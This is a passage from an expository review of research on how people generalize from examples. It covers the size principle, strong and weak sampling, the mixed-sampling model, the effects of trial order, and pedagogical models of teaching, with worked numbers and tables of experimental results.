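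These ratios depend heavily on how size is measured. If size were the number of matching objects in the test array, which has four dogs, two of them Dalmatians, three examples would favour "Dalmatian" by only 8 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum say that the constant isn't critical and that values around 0.05 or 0.10 work well, but with 0.10 the 65 to 1 ratio falls to about 21 to 1. The experiments can show that narrower categories gain from repeated examples, but not that the gain is as large as any particular measure of size implies.

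The tree also determines the prior. A cluster's prior is proportional to the length of the branch above it, which is the difference between its height and that of the next cluster up. A long branch means that the cluster's members are much more similar to one another than to anything outside it. This prior helps the model avoid some implausible answers. For example, one cluster in the tree contains, in effect, the dogs with a lot of white on them. It is slightly smaller than "dogs", so the size principle gives it a slightly higher likelihood whenever the examples fit both. But its branch is only 0.023 long, compared with 0.131 for "dogs", so "dogs" has the higher posterior probability.

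With this prior alone, the model's predictions correlated with the adults' answers at 0.89, but it underestimated how often adults would extend a word from one Dalmatian to other dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum then added a basic-level bias, which multiplies the prior of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by ten. They reasoned that adults nearly always name things at the basic level, so a new word is likely to name a basic-level category.

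With the heights given above, and leaving branch lengths aside, a tenfold bias toward "dog" turns odds of 4 to 1 for "Dalmatian" after one example into 2.5 to 1 for "dog". After three examples, the odds for "Dalmatian" are 65 to 1 without the bias and 6.5 to 1 with it. The bias raised the model's correlation with the adults' answers to 0.99 but made no real difference for the children (0.91 without it and 0.89 with it). Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire the bias as they learn how adults use words.

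The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only twelve averages (four kinds of example set at three levels), most of them close to 0% or 100%. Xu and Tenenbaum also chose the strength of the bias to fit the data, and they had asked people to base their similarity ratings on whatever had mattered to them in the word task. Still, the tree is the same whether people see one example or three, so the tree alone can't make the model generalize more narrowly after three.

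When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size term, the model still behaved reasonably after one example, but its predictions did not sharpen after three. Much the same had happened with the corresponding model in the number game.

Several non-Bayesian models had the same problem. Two generalized to new objects based on their similarity to the examples. Another was a simple associative network, which strengthens the link between a word and every feature present when someone says it. Every Dalmatian has the features of Dalmatians, dogs and animals, so the word's links to all three sets of features strengthen at the same rate, however many Dalmatians the network is shown. A rule of always choosing the smallest category that fits did well after three examples but generalized far too narrowly after one.

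This comparison rules out simple versions of the alternatives. Xu and Tenenbaum accept that one could modify an associative network so that links to more specific features grow at a different rate, which would build in something like the size principle. Also, none of the models they tried included what people notice and remember when they look at three pictures.

### Comparison without inference

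Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) argued that what people notice and remember might fully explain the results. Psychologists have long known that how far people generalize depends on how varied the examples are, what order they come in, and whether people see them together or separately. People who see two similar things side by side tend to compare them. They notice small details that the two share, remember those details better, and later look for them in other things. Someone who sees only one thing has nothing to compare it with and forms a vaguer impression of it.

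A person glancing between three green peppers in a row might notice that each has a dark green patch near the stem, and so pick only the two other green peppers in the array that have the same patch. If the same peppers appeared one at a time, the person might notice only that they were all light green, and would also pick a yellowish-green pepper of another kind.

This account explains the pattern that Xu and Tenenbaum found without using hypotheses, their sizes, or beliefs about where the examples came from. It is also consistent with their repeated-naming test, because a child who hears one terrier named three times has no other terrier to compare it with, as a child shown three terriers does.

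The two explanations need not conflict. Xu and Tenenbaum offer a theory of what a learner ought to conclude and why, and say they are not describing the steps people go through. Careful comparison could be how people approximate the size principle. If so, people should still narrow their guesses when the examples come one after another, as long as they notice and remember them, because the formula includes the number of examples but not their timing.

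Spencer and colleagues tested this with 58 adults, using the same kinds of pictures and the same array. In their first experiment, people saw the three examples together, as before. In the second, each example appeared for one second and vanished before the next appeared in a different place. The sequence ran twice before the array appeared, then kept repeating until the person finished. The third experiment used six examples instead of three and showed them all in the same spot, where differences between successive pictures are easy to see. The table gives the share of basic-level matches that people chose.

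| How people saw the narrow set | People | After one example | After the narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three together | 19 | 48% | 11% |
| Three in sequence | 20 | 31% | 53% |
| Six in sequence | 19 | 40% | 52% |

The result in the first row matches Xu and Tenenbaum's finding. The second row shows the reverse effect, where seeing three Dalmatians in sequence made people more willing to include other dogs. In the third row, six examples made no significant difference. Using the heights that Tenenbaum and Xu gave, six Dalmatians should favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by about 4,200 to 1, which should have outweighed even a strong preference for "dog".

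Spencer and colleagues designed their third experiment to address the possibility that people had taken the flashing pictures for several views of one dog. People would then have had one example, not three or six, and the size principle would give them no reason to narrow their guess. In the third experiment, the screen told people how many objects there were. In informal conversations after the second experiment, people also seemed to know that they had seen different dogs. Even if people had mistaken three dogs for one, that would explain why the effect disappeared but not why it reversed.

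At face value, these results count against the size principle both as an account of mechanism and as a description of behaviour. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian model applies at most to examples that people see close together in space and time. That would be a severe limit, because children seldom see three Dalmatians at once. Jenkins et al. (2015) give a more ordinary case, in which a child hears "fep" applied to one Labrador and, a few minutes later, to a distinctly different one.

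Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison account doesn't readily explain Xu and Tenenbaum's separate finding that people generalize more narrowly when a teacher chose the examples than when they chose the examples themselves.

### The order of the trials

The two sets of experiments differed in the order of examples as well as in timing. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults all saw the single examples before the sets of three, whereas people in Spencer and colleagues' two sequential experiments saw the sets of three or six first.

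Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, tried to separate the two. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 people in each, and preregistered ten of them. They varied the timing of the examples and the order of the trials, along with two smaller details: whether trials of the same type came in a block, and whether the single Dalmatian and the three Dalmatians had the same made-up name.

They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among people. A value of 1 is large. Positive values mean that people chose fewer basic-level matches after three examples than after one, as the size principle predicts. Each cell of the table covers three experiments.

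| Timing of the examples | Single examples first | Three examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| In sequence | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Lewis and Frank reproduced both sides' results, including the reversal. But when the single-example trials came first, the effect was just as large whether people saw the examples in sequence or together. When the three-example trials came first, the effect vanished even if people saw the examples together. In a combined analysis with the earlier studies, trial order influenced the size of the effect very strongly, while timing alone had no reliable influence.

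Spencer and colleagues' own data already showed signs of this. They had run two supplementary experiments in which the three examples appeared together but came before the single example, and they took the results as evidence that order didn't matter. People chose 25% of the basic-level matches after one example and 17% after three in the first experiment, and 16% and 11% in the second. The gap had shrunk from 37 percentage points in the main experiment to 8 and 5, mostly because people chose far fewer matches after a single example.

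Lewis and Frank explain the caution by arguing that when someone has just seen three Dalmatians, one more is in effect a fourth example. Four Dalmatians are a slightly bigger coincidence than three, so people should be cautious on both kinds of trial, and if anything a little more so on the later one. On this reading, the size principle still describes what people do, but the experimenters counted one example on the later trial when there were in effect four.

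If people were counting examples of a word, as this explanation holds, a new name should have started a new count. Yet the results were much the same whether the fourth Dalmatian had the old name or a different one. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the names because the task never tested them on these. That may be right, but then it is less clear that the experiment is about learning words. The comparison account could easily explain the result, since people who have just learned to look for spots will keep looking for them whatever the next object is called.

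The order of the trials doesn't account for everything either. When the three examples came first, no earlier trial with a single Dalmatian could have influenced people's choices. In that order, people chose 17% or 11% of the basic-level matches when Spencer and colleagues showed the three examples together, but 53% when they showed them in sequence. Lewis and Frank found the same tendency in their larger samples when the three examples came first.

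They offer an explanation they call highly speculative: sequences are harder to follow, and people who feel unsure fall back on the basic level. Spencer and colleagues had said something similar. The reversal appears only in the version of the task where the three examples come both first and in sequence, so it doesn't refute the size principle as a general description. But it does suggest that the number of examples matters only as far as people manage to take them in together, which favours attention and memory as the mechanism.

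The cleanest way to settle the dispute would be to show each person only one kind of trial, as Lewis and Frank recommend, so that earlier trials can't affect later ones. Xu and Tenenbaum used this design with children and found the effect, but the children could see all three toys at once.

### Two models of the same data

For a decade, the Bayesian account had a mathematical model but the comparison account did not. In *Learning Words in Space and Time* (2021), Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues introduced a model of the comparison account and tested it against a Bayesian model on Spencer and colleagues' three experiments.

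Their model is a dynamic neural field, which simulates activity in populations of neurons. Objects that are close in space, time and features produce neighbouring patches of activity, which affect one another. The patches therefore interact differently when three similar peppers are shown together than when they are shown one at a time. Generalization in the simulations was narrow in the first case and broad in the second.

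Jenkins and colleagues also gave the Bayesian model a fairer chance than the 2007 version would have had by allowing it to use either of two likelihoods in a given experiment. One was the usual (1/size)^n, and the other was 1/size regardless of the number of examples. They call the second option weak sampling, following Xu and Tenenbaum, although weak sampling usually means giving every consistent hypothesis a likelihood of 1. Their version amounts to treating all the examples as a single one, which is what people ought to do if they think they are seeing the same dog again.

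The neural model fitted the data better, including on measures that penalize a model for having more adjustable parameters. One reason is that neither option lets the Bayesian learner include more dogs after three Dalmatians than after one, as people did when the examples came in sequence. With the first option, the learner narrows its guess after three Dalmatians, and with the second, three Dalmatians have the same effect as one.

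This is a success for the comparison account as a theory of mechanism, since it shows that a detailed process can produce both the effect and its reversal. However, the Bayesian model was tested where it was weakest, because the larger sets came first in both sequential experiments in the data. When the single examples came first, Lewis and Frank found no reversal and a large effect in the usual direction. A model that explains the reversal by timing alone would mispredict those results. A Bayesian learner that kept count across trials, as Lewis and Frank propose, would at least predict a slight reversal when the larger sets come first. The 2021 comparison therefore counts against one Bayesian model of one set of experiments, and leaves open whether another Bayesian model could do better.

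### Examples on separate occasions

In all of these experiments, even the sequential ones, learners see the examples of a word within a few seconds of one another, in a single task. Outside the laboratory, learners encounter a word's examples on different days and in different places.

In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell asked adults to work out what a word meant from several separate situations, and each time the word referred to a Dalmatian. There was little sign that this coincidence shifted people towards the narrower meaning. They still preferred "dog" after three Dalmatians, and just as strongly after five.

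A basic-level bias as strong as the one Xu and Tenenbaum used can't explain this. If each example favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 4 to 1, five Dalmatians favour it by about 1,000 to 1, and a tenfold preference for "dog" would reduce those odds only to about 100 to 1. So these results are evidence against the size principle as a description of behaviour, at least if people remember the examples and treat them as random draws from the word's meaning.

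Wang and Trueswell's *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences* (2019) examined how people learn words with narrow meanings, such as "Dalmatian." Their *Spotting Dalmatians* (2019) tested children, who also preferred the meaning "dog" for a word that had been used only for Dalmatians. In a second experiment, with 20 children, some reached the narrower meaning after an adult added the hint "It's a kind of dog."

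Wang and Trueswell suggest that learners carry a meaning from one occasion to the next and don't keep the set of examples. On the first occasion, a child sees a Dalmatian, guesses that the word means "dog", and stores the guess. The next time, the child sees another Dalmatian and keeps the guess because this one is a dog too. After five occasions the guess still fits, but the child has no record that all five dogs were Dalmatians, so the child can't notice the coincidence and apply the size principle.

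Xu and Tenenbaum had anticipated part of this problem when they asked why young children know so few subordinate and superordinate words if three examples are enough to learn one. They answered that examples in real life are spread out in time, so children may forget them. If so, the size principle can still explain what people can do with examples in front of them, but children may not learn many of their words that way.

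The hint about "a kind of dog" suggests that language itself is another source of information. In *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, Choe and Papafragou (2023) look at what a speaker is likely to mean by choosing one word over another, whereas the usual view is that people learn words like "poodle" from what is present each time someone uses them. If a speaker who could have said "dog" uses an unfamiliar word, the listener has some reason to think that it means something else, even after one example. Choe and Papafragou (2025) study superordinate words such as "animal" and how patterns in the language learners hear might help them learn these words. These proposals make the size principle less necessary as an explanation of how people learn narrow and broad words, though they don't show that it is false.

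Another interpretation is that people who fail to narrow are making no mistake. If a child's father names whatever walks past, and the neighbour owns several Dalmatians, the child might hear three of them named in a week. This is weak sampling, so the three Dalmatians are evidence about which dogs live nearby, not evidence against the meaning "dog".

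## Weak sampling and mixtures of the two assumptions

A child whose father names whatever walks past is learning under weak sampling, and people and animals learn much of what they know this way. A bird comes across a worm, eats it and finds out whether it is edible, rather than drawing it from a collection of edible worms. Shepard had this kind of case in mind. He argued, as Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, that nature typically selects an item without regard to whether it lies in the consequential region.

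Weak sampling also fits many cases in which somebody chooses the examples. Suppose a scientist wants to know at which temperatures a bacterium can survive, tests food kept at 20, 25 and 30 degrees, and finds live bacteria each time. There is no result at 40 degrees because the scientist didn't test at that temperature, so its absence is not evidence about the bacterium. Evan Heit's 1998 Bayesian model of inductive reasoning treats examples the same way. It deals with arguments such as "lions have sesamoid bones, so polar bears do too", where the person who wrote the argument chose lions as the example.

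### Odds that never move

Because the likelihoods cancel under weak sampling, the odds between two hypotheses that both contain the example stay where the prior put them:

P(h1 | x) / P(h2 | x) = P(h1) / P(h2).

A doctor who initially considers the narrow range (55 to 64) and the wide range (40 to 79) equally likely will still do so after seeing a thousand healthy patients with levels between 55 and 64.

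Only a sick patient, or a healthy one outside the narrow range, could change this. Shepard and Kannappan describe generalization as approaching the true pattern as the learner finds out which further stimuli have the consequence and which don't. Navarro and colleagues derive a formula for a learner who starts out considering every interval on the scale equally likely. If the highest healthy level so far is 60, the probability that 70 is healthy is (100 − 70)/(100 − 60), or 75%, however many patients the doctor has seen.

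Weak sampling becomes less plausible as positive examples accumulate. If 40 of the 101 levels in the waiting room are healthy and all levels are equally common, the chance that ten people in a row are all healthy is about 1 in 10,000. A doctor who has met ten healthy people and no sick ones should suspect that someone is selecting them. Hendrickson and colleagues therefore call weak sampling untenable when many items all have to belong to the same category. But the size principle also requires the selection to be random within the category, and a run of healthy people doesn't establish that.

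### Learning labels and learning where examples come from

Machine learning similarly distinguishes discriminative learners from generative ones. A discriminative learner models how likely each label is given the input, for example how likely a patient with a level of 60 is to be healthy. A generative learner models how the inputs arise, for example how likely a healthy patient is to have a level of 60.

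Weak sampling corresponds to the discriminative approach. The probability of meeting an item x and finding that it belongs to the concept is

P(x) × P(x belongs | x, h).

As with the patient from the waiting room, the size of h appears in neither factor.

Under strong sampling, the concept is fixed first and x is then drawn from it, so the learner needs P(x | h). These probabilities must add up to 1 over the members of h, so each member has a lower probability when the set is larger. This produces the size term.

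A discriminative learner therefore depends on negative examples. If a spam filter that learns only to assign labels is trained only on spam, it can get every training label right by calling everything spam. A generative filter would learn what spam looks like, and could detect that a dentist's reminder doesn't fit.

Both strong and weak sampling occur in everyday life. Hendrickson and colleagues give the example of a soccer match, where sampling is strong because the league first picks two teams and the players then come from those teams. Sampling is weak when someone guesses the colours of passing cars, because the cars are not selected by colour.

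This distinction may explain why psychologists studying categorization have seldom needed a size principle. Nosofsky's exemplar model describes how people categorize very well, and in it generalization falls off around each stored example at the same rate however many examples there are, which amounts to weak sampling. In *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013) suggest that the instructions in categorization experiments often imply weak sampling, and credit Hsu and Griffiths (2010) with a similar idea.

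### The mixed model

Most real examples give some information about a concept's limits, but they are not independent random draws from it. Navarro and colleagues illustrate this with someone learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are Victoria Bitter, at 4.6% alcohol. The third is Tooheys New, also 4.6%, and the fourth is Coopers Pale Ale, at 4.5%.

If these were four independent draws from all the beers in the world, they would be strong evidence that beer contains between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter is the same beer as the first, Tooheys New is another lager, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places. Perhaps only one or two of the four should count as independent draws. A drinker who reasons this way will be less surprised by Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol.

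In Navarro and colleagues' mixed model, θ is the probability that any one example is strongly sampled. If X is the set of all possible items and |X| is their number, then

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if x is in h, and 0 otherwise.

Setting θ to 0 gives weak sampling and setting it to 1 gives strong sampling.

In the tropics example, Brisbane has an 80% chance of being tropical under weak sampling and a 75% chance under strong sampling. A θ of 0.33 lowers the chance from 80% to 77%, which is more than half of the full drop.

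Differences in θ matter more when there are more examples. The next table uses Navarro and colleagues' formulas to show the probability that a level of 70 on the hormone scale is healthy, again assuming that every interval is equally likely at the start.

| θ | After two patients, at 52 and 60 | After six more between 52 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 14% |
| 1 | 49% | 0.8% |

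The model also gives a reason for conservatism, an older finding that people tend to revise their beliefs more slowly than a simple use of Bayes' rule would imply. Slow revision is sensible if observations are often copies of one another or unreliable in other ways.

Navarro and colleagues suggest reading θ as the share of observations that count, so that n observations are worth about θn genuine draws. This is only a rough guide. In the doctor example, the narrow range has 10 levels and the wide range has 40. At θ = 0.33, each patient inside the narrow range favours it by about 2.7 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under strong sampling. Ten such patients are therefore worth about seven genuine draws, whereas the θn rule gives about three.

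Any θ above zero eventually leads to the same conclusion as strong sampling. At θ = 0.01, data from one patient favour the narrow range by only 1.07 to 1, but data from a hundred favour it by about 1,300 to 1. Navarro and colleagues use this to reconcile two bodies of research. A learner with a tiny θ would look like a weak sampler in an hour-long experiment but could still learn a language from positive examples over several years, which a learner with a θ of exactly zero could not do.

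### Bacteria, flowers and bandicoots

Navarro and colleagues studied what people assume when nobody tells them how the examples arose. They gave 22 undergraduates in Adelaide three problems, about the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that gives a plant cream flowers, and the hours when bandicoots forage.

Each problem showed the known cases as black dots on a scale. People used a slider to rate the probability that each of 24 other values would also qualify. They then rated the same values twice more, each time after seeing additional dots. The number of dots increased from three to five to ten for the bacteria and the flowers, and from one to three to five for the bandicoots. Each person made 216 judgments in all.

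The simplest test of tightening is whether ratings fell for values beyond the edge of the dots when new dots left that edge in place. Weak sampling predicts no change in these ratings, while any θ above zero predicts a fall. The ratings fell by 2.3 percentage points on average, and they fell for 17 of the 22 people. If each person's ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, 17 or more people would show a fall in only about one in 120 experiments.

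So the tightening is real but small. The average probably understates it somewhat because it includes values far from the dots, where ratings could not fall much further.

Navarro and colleagues then fitted the mixed model to each person separately, which earlier work had not done. For each person and problem, they estimated θ and a second number describing the person's prior over the width of the range. A single set of ratings can't separate θ from the prior, as the case of the two doctors showed. The median correlation between the model's predictions and a person's 72 ratings on a problem was 0.77.

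That is a good fit for individual ratings, but it isn't strong evidence about sampling, because any curve that is high over the dots and falls on both sides would match much of what people did. The evidence about sampling comes from how the ratings changed as dots were added.

The estimates of θ varied widely between people. On the bacteria problem, one person had a θ of 0.02 and another a θ of 0.47, yet their ratings were similar after three dots because their different priors offset the difference in θ. Their ratings diverged as more dots appeared. On the bandicoot problem, two people with a θ of 1 but very different priors disagreed after one dot, and their ratings became more similar with each new set.

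Most people had a low θ for the bacteria and the flowers, and some showed no tightening, but higher values were more common for the bandicoots. Navarro and colleagues hadn't expected this difference and saw two possible reasons. The bandicoot problem started with a single dot, so the number of dots grew by a larger factor, which might have made the pattern more noticeable. Or people might have paid attention to how the data were collected in each story. In the bacteria story, experimenters heated or chilled food to particular temperatures, so the positions of the dots reflected their choices. The bandicoot data came from a field study, where nobody chose when the animals would appear.

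Navarro and colleagues say a θ of 1 is, in a sense, correct, because all the dots had to lie within the true range. By that standard, most people were too cautious. But the researchers' point about experimental control suggests that people with a low θ on the bacteria problem may simply have understood the story.

### The helpful guide

The second experiment tried to separate the two explanations. Twenty people, most of them graduate students, imagined exploring a tropical island and judging which fruits, birds and leaves would be good to eat or chew. Eight of them read that a local guide had handed them the good examples. The other twelve read that they had collected the examples themselves. The experiment used the same three arrangements of dots as before, but assigned them to the stories at random. (To help people take the stories seriously, there was background music, and there were pith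 helmets.)

Ratings beyond the edge fell by an average of 3.0 points, close to the earlier figure, and the model's median correlation with individual ratings rose to 0.90. The guide made no detectable difference to θ (p = 0.95). The arrangement of dots may have affected θ, but the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). In their abstract, Navarro and colleagues say this demonstrates that the structure of the data influences the mixture, which is more than the experiment supports.

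The result for the guide is also weak evidence, because with eight people in one group and twelve in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Navarro and colleagues think the stories were too subtle, and note that an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which people watched the selection happen did find a difference. The guide also doesn't exactly fit strong sampling, because someone who wants a visitor to enjoy the fruit will hand over good fruit but has no reason to pick evenly from the whole range of good colours.

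Vong and colleagues made the stories more explicit and tested far more people, 318 of them online. Participants judged the temperatures at which bacteria would survive. In the strong-sampling version, scientists had chosen temperatures at which they knew the bacteria were alive. In the weak-sampling version, an automated process had tested various temperatures. After excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood the task, Vong and colleagues found that those given the strong-sampling story generalized less widely and had higher estimates of θ. People do seem to take a sampling story into account if it is explicit enough.

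Generalization still tightened slowly. In the version with one type of bacteria, going from three examples to six made no significant difference, even with the strong-sampling story. Generalization clearly tightened in a follow-up with many more examples. This pattern fits a θ between 0 and 1 better than either extreme.

### Lions, tigers and raccoons

The experiments so far used positions on a scale, but Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, looked for the size principle in arguments about animals. Participants compared two arguments that raccoons secrete uric acid crystals, one based on the premise that lions, tigers and house cats do, and the other on the premise that just one of these animals does.

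If all mammals share a property, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be cats. Under strong sampling, the argument that all mammals have the property should therefore look weaker with three cats as examples than with one, even though three provide more evidence. Older models of such arguments, which rely on similarity or shared features, don't take sampling into account and never rate the argument with one example as stronger.

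Fernbach divided 41 students into three groups. One group read that the facts came from opening a biology book at random pages within a section on animals with the property, which is strong sampling. A second group read that someone had picked animals and then checked each for the property, which is weak sampling. The third group read nothing about sampling.

| Instructions | Answers that favoured the three-animal argument |
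|---|---|
| Strong sampling | 43% |
| Weak sampling | 73% |
| None | 66% |

The instructions clearly mattered, but even when they spelled out strong sampling, only 30% of answers favoured the single animal, and the rest judged the arguments equal. Without instructions, people answered much as they did under weak sampling. Fernbach concluded that strong sampling is not a good general description of how people judge such arguments. He suggested that most people rely on intuitive similarity and only a few make the effort to reason about sampling. According to Fernbach, Heit had already objected in 2001 that the idea that adding premises can weaken an argument conflicts with much of the research in this area.

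However, the experiment may be a weaker test of the size principle than it appears. Suppose a learner starts with four equally likely hypotheses about which animals have the property: only lions, only the three cats, only five mammals including the cats and raccoons, or all of 20 animals. Under strong sampling, a single lion makes "only lions" the most probable hypothesis and gives raccoons a 16% probability of having the property. Adding tigers and house cats rules out "only lions", and the probability for raccoons rises slightly, to 18%. This learner would favour the argument with three animals while following the size principle exactly. Without "only lions" on the list, the probability would fall from 43% to 18%. The experiment can't distinguish between people ignoring the size principle and people thinking that a single species might be the only one with the property.

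The comparison between the groups avoids this problem because all three judged the same arguments. It supports the view that people can use information about sampling, but it provides less evidence about how closely they follow the formula.

### One category and two

Research on generalization and research on sorting still appear to contradict each other. More examples of a single category usually make people more reluctant to extend it to new items. But when people choose between two categories, more examples of one usually make them more willing to put a new item there.

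Hendrickson and colleagues tested both with the same pictures, rectangles that differed in the position or height of a line. People saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category with a made-up name, spread over the same range. These were the only examples in one experiment, while in another people also saw four examples of a second category further along the scale. The table shows how much the eight extra examples changed people's judgments of whether an item just beyond the first category belonged to it.

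| Categories shown | Type of answer | Change with 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes or no | −13.3 points |
| One | Probability | −12.4 points |
| Two | Choice of category | +7.4 points |
| Two | Probability | +2.0 points |

When there was only one category, people narrowed it considerably, and both results were statistically reliable. The change was much larger than the 2.3 points Navarro and colleagues found, but Hendrickson and colleagues tripled the number of examples and looked only at items fairly close to them. When there were two categories, people widened the first one if they had to choose. If they gave probabilities instead, the 2.0-point change could be chance, since the plausible values ran from −3.3 to 7.2.

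The widening makes sense if the number of examples indicates how common each category is. After four examples of each, a learner might think the next item is equally likely to come from either. After 12 of one and 4 of the other, the chance that it comes from the first is 13/18, or 72%, in the version of the Bayesian model that Hendrickson and colleagues use. The learner will then usually assign an item that could belong to either category to the more common one.

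Strong sampling has the opposite effect, which is larger in their model because the effect of the size principle grows exponentially with the number of examples, while the effect of the count grows only in proportion. Strong sampling therefore predicts that generalization will narrow even with two categories, but it did not. The results fit better if people assume strong sampling when they see only one category and weak sampling when they see two. This is reasonable because a long run of examples from one category suggests that someone selected them, while a mixture could easily come from picking objects at random and labelling them afterwards.

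Vong and colleagues' follow-up doesn't fit this neatly, because people also narrowed their judgments when there were two types of bacteria. But everyone in it was told the strong-sampling story, and Hendrickson and colleagues point out two further differences. Both types gained examples, not just one, and people rated only one type, which could have led them to treat the task as if there were a single category.

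In a third experiment, with 298 people and two categories, Hendrickson and colleagues varied the explanation for why one category had eight extra examples. People who read that all 16 objects were a random selection from a catalogue widened the larger category, compared with people who saw four examples of each. People who read that a helpful teacher had picked the extra examples neither widened nor narrowed it.

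The teacher story explains why people didn't widen the category, because examples that a teacher adds on purpose don't show how common the category is. But the extra examples came from the category itself, so strong sampling predicts that people should narrow it here too, and the teacher story doesn't explain why they didn't. Hendrickson and colleagues acknowledge that neither the exemplar model nor the Bayesian one explains why people switch from one sampling assumption to another.

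## Examples chosen to be helpful

A teacher who picks extra examples chooses the ones she thinks will get the idea across, and neither weak nor strong sampling describes this.

People learn much of what they know from what others choose to show them. Shafto, Goodman and Frank stress in *Learning from others* that data in social settings result from human actions. A parent teaching a child the word "dog", for example, doesn't choose dogs at random. On this view, uniform random draws only approximate how people give examples. Strong sampling correctly assumes that the examples come from the concept, but it leaves out why someone chose these examples over others.

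People seem to look for that reason. Hayes, Banner and Navarro (2017), in *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning*, repeat an example from Medin and colleagues. Someone who learns that zebras and skunks share an unfamiliar property may guess that it has to do with stripes. The two animals have little else in common, so the pair looks like a hint.

### The teaching model

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model helpful selection with a teacher and a learner. The teacher knows the true hypothesis h and chooses some data d, meaning one or more examples. She favours data that would leave the learner with a strong belief in h:

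P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α controls how strongly the teacher favors data that would make the learner confident in h. When α is 0, she is equally likely to pick any data that fit the concept, which is strong sampling if she can show only positive examples. As α grows, she becomes more likely to pick the data that would leave the learner most confident in h. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so if one set of data would leave the learner twice as confident in h as another, she is twice as likely to choose it.

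The learner knows that the teacher chooses this way, and uses her probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to first assume that the teacher picks examples at random and work out what the learner would believe, then work out what a teacher would show that learner, what a learner who knew this would believe, and so on until the numbers stop changing, at what is called a fixed point. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through this loop in their heads.

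Suppose the concept is {a}, {a, b} or {a, b, c}, all equally likely, and the teacher shows one item. A learner who assumes strong sampling gives item b a likelihood of 1/2 under {a, b} and 1/3 under {a, b, c}. After seeing b, the learner therefore assigns {a, b} a probability of 0.60. After seeing a, the learner would assign {a, b} a probability of 0.27, because {a} gets 0.55. A teacher with {a, b} in mind therefore shows b with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.27), or 0.69. The same calculation for each concept gives the teacher's probabilities after one round.

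| True concept | Shows a | Shows b | Shows c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

A learner who expects this and sees b compares 0.69 with 0.25, so belief in {a, b} becomes 0.69/(0.69 + 0.25), or about 0.73. A second round raises it to 0.79 and a third to 0.83, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. At the fixed point, a stands for {a}, b for {a, b} and c for {a, b, c}, so a single example identifies the set. Belief converges faster when the teacher has a higher α. With α at 2, the first round alone gives 0.86.

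The example b is evidence against {a, b, c} under both strong sampling and helpful selection. Under strong sampling, this is because any given member is less likely to be drawn from a larger set. If the examples are chosen to be helpful, it is because a teacher who meant {a, b, c} could have shown c, which would have left no doubt about the set.

The second reason does not depend on the first. If the learner starts from weak sampling, the example b leaves {a, b} and {a, b, c} each with probability 0.50, and one round of teaching still raises {a, b} to 0.69. So a person who favours the smaller concept may be thinking about what a helpful teacher would have shown, without assuming that examples are drawn at random from the concept.

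The starting point can affect the final answer too, because the two equations often have more than one solution. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when the teacher can also show negative examples, and from strong sampling when she can't.

### Spreading examples out

A teacher can convey that a concept is broad by choosing examples that lie far apart, as in the choice of c for {a, b, c}. Random draws do this only by luck, since two draws from a range are on average a third of its length apart, and only about one pair in 100 spans at least nine-tenths of it.

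If the concept is a rectangle on a board, the best two positive examples are opposite corners. A learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the two points, and a teacher who expects this will choose corners. With such a teacher, two points support a strong guess. Shafto and colleagues point out that a learner who treats the points as random needs six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle, two inside it and four just outside.

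Children seem to understand how to choose helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Rhodes, Gelman and Brickman asked six-year-olds to teach someone a fact about dogs. The children tended to choose a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie as examples rather than three Dalmatians.

Variety also broadens generalization under strong sampling, but in a different way. Ransom (2019), in *What lies behind the data*, imagines a cook who wants to avoid eggs of 45 grams or less. Her supplier's first three eggs weigh 49, 51 and 50 grams, and the fourth weighs 75. Under strong sampling, the heavy egg should make light eggs seem more likely to her, because it suggests a wide range, which may extend in both directions. But if the supplier had handed her just two eggs, of 49 and 75 grams, to show her the range he sells, she should take 49 grams to be roughly the lightest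 and worry less about eggs of 45.

The most helpful examples sometimes lie away from a category's boundary. In a 1997 study by Avrahami and colleagues, people teaching categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line mostly chose positive examples well away from the boundary. Shapes near the boundary were hard to tell apart, so a learner could easily have misclassified them. Shafto and colleagues found that their model made broadly the same choices once they assumed that the learner perceived the shapes imperfectly.

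### The teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with games in which people either chose examples for an imaginary learner or learned from examples attributed to an imaginary teacher.

The first experiment used rectangles and 73 students at the University of Louisville. Eighteen started with the teaching task. They saw a rectangle and clicked on two points, and the screen marked each as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of their positive examples were in the corners, and 97% of their negative examples were in the nearest of three zones outside the rectangle. Random sampling of either kind would have spread the positive examples evenly across the rectangle.

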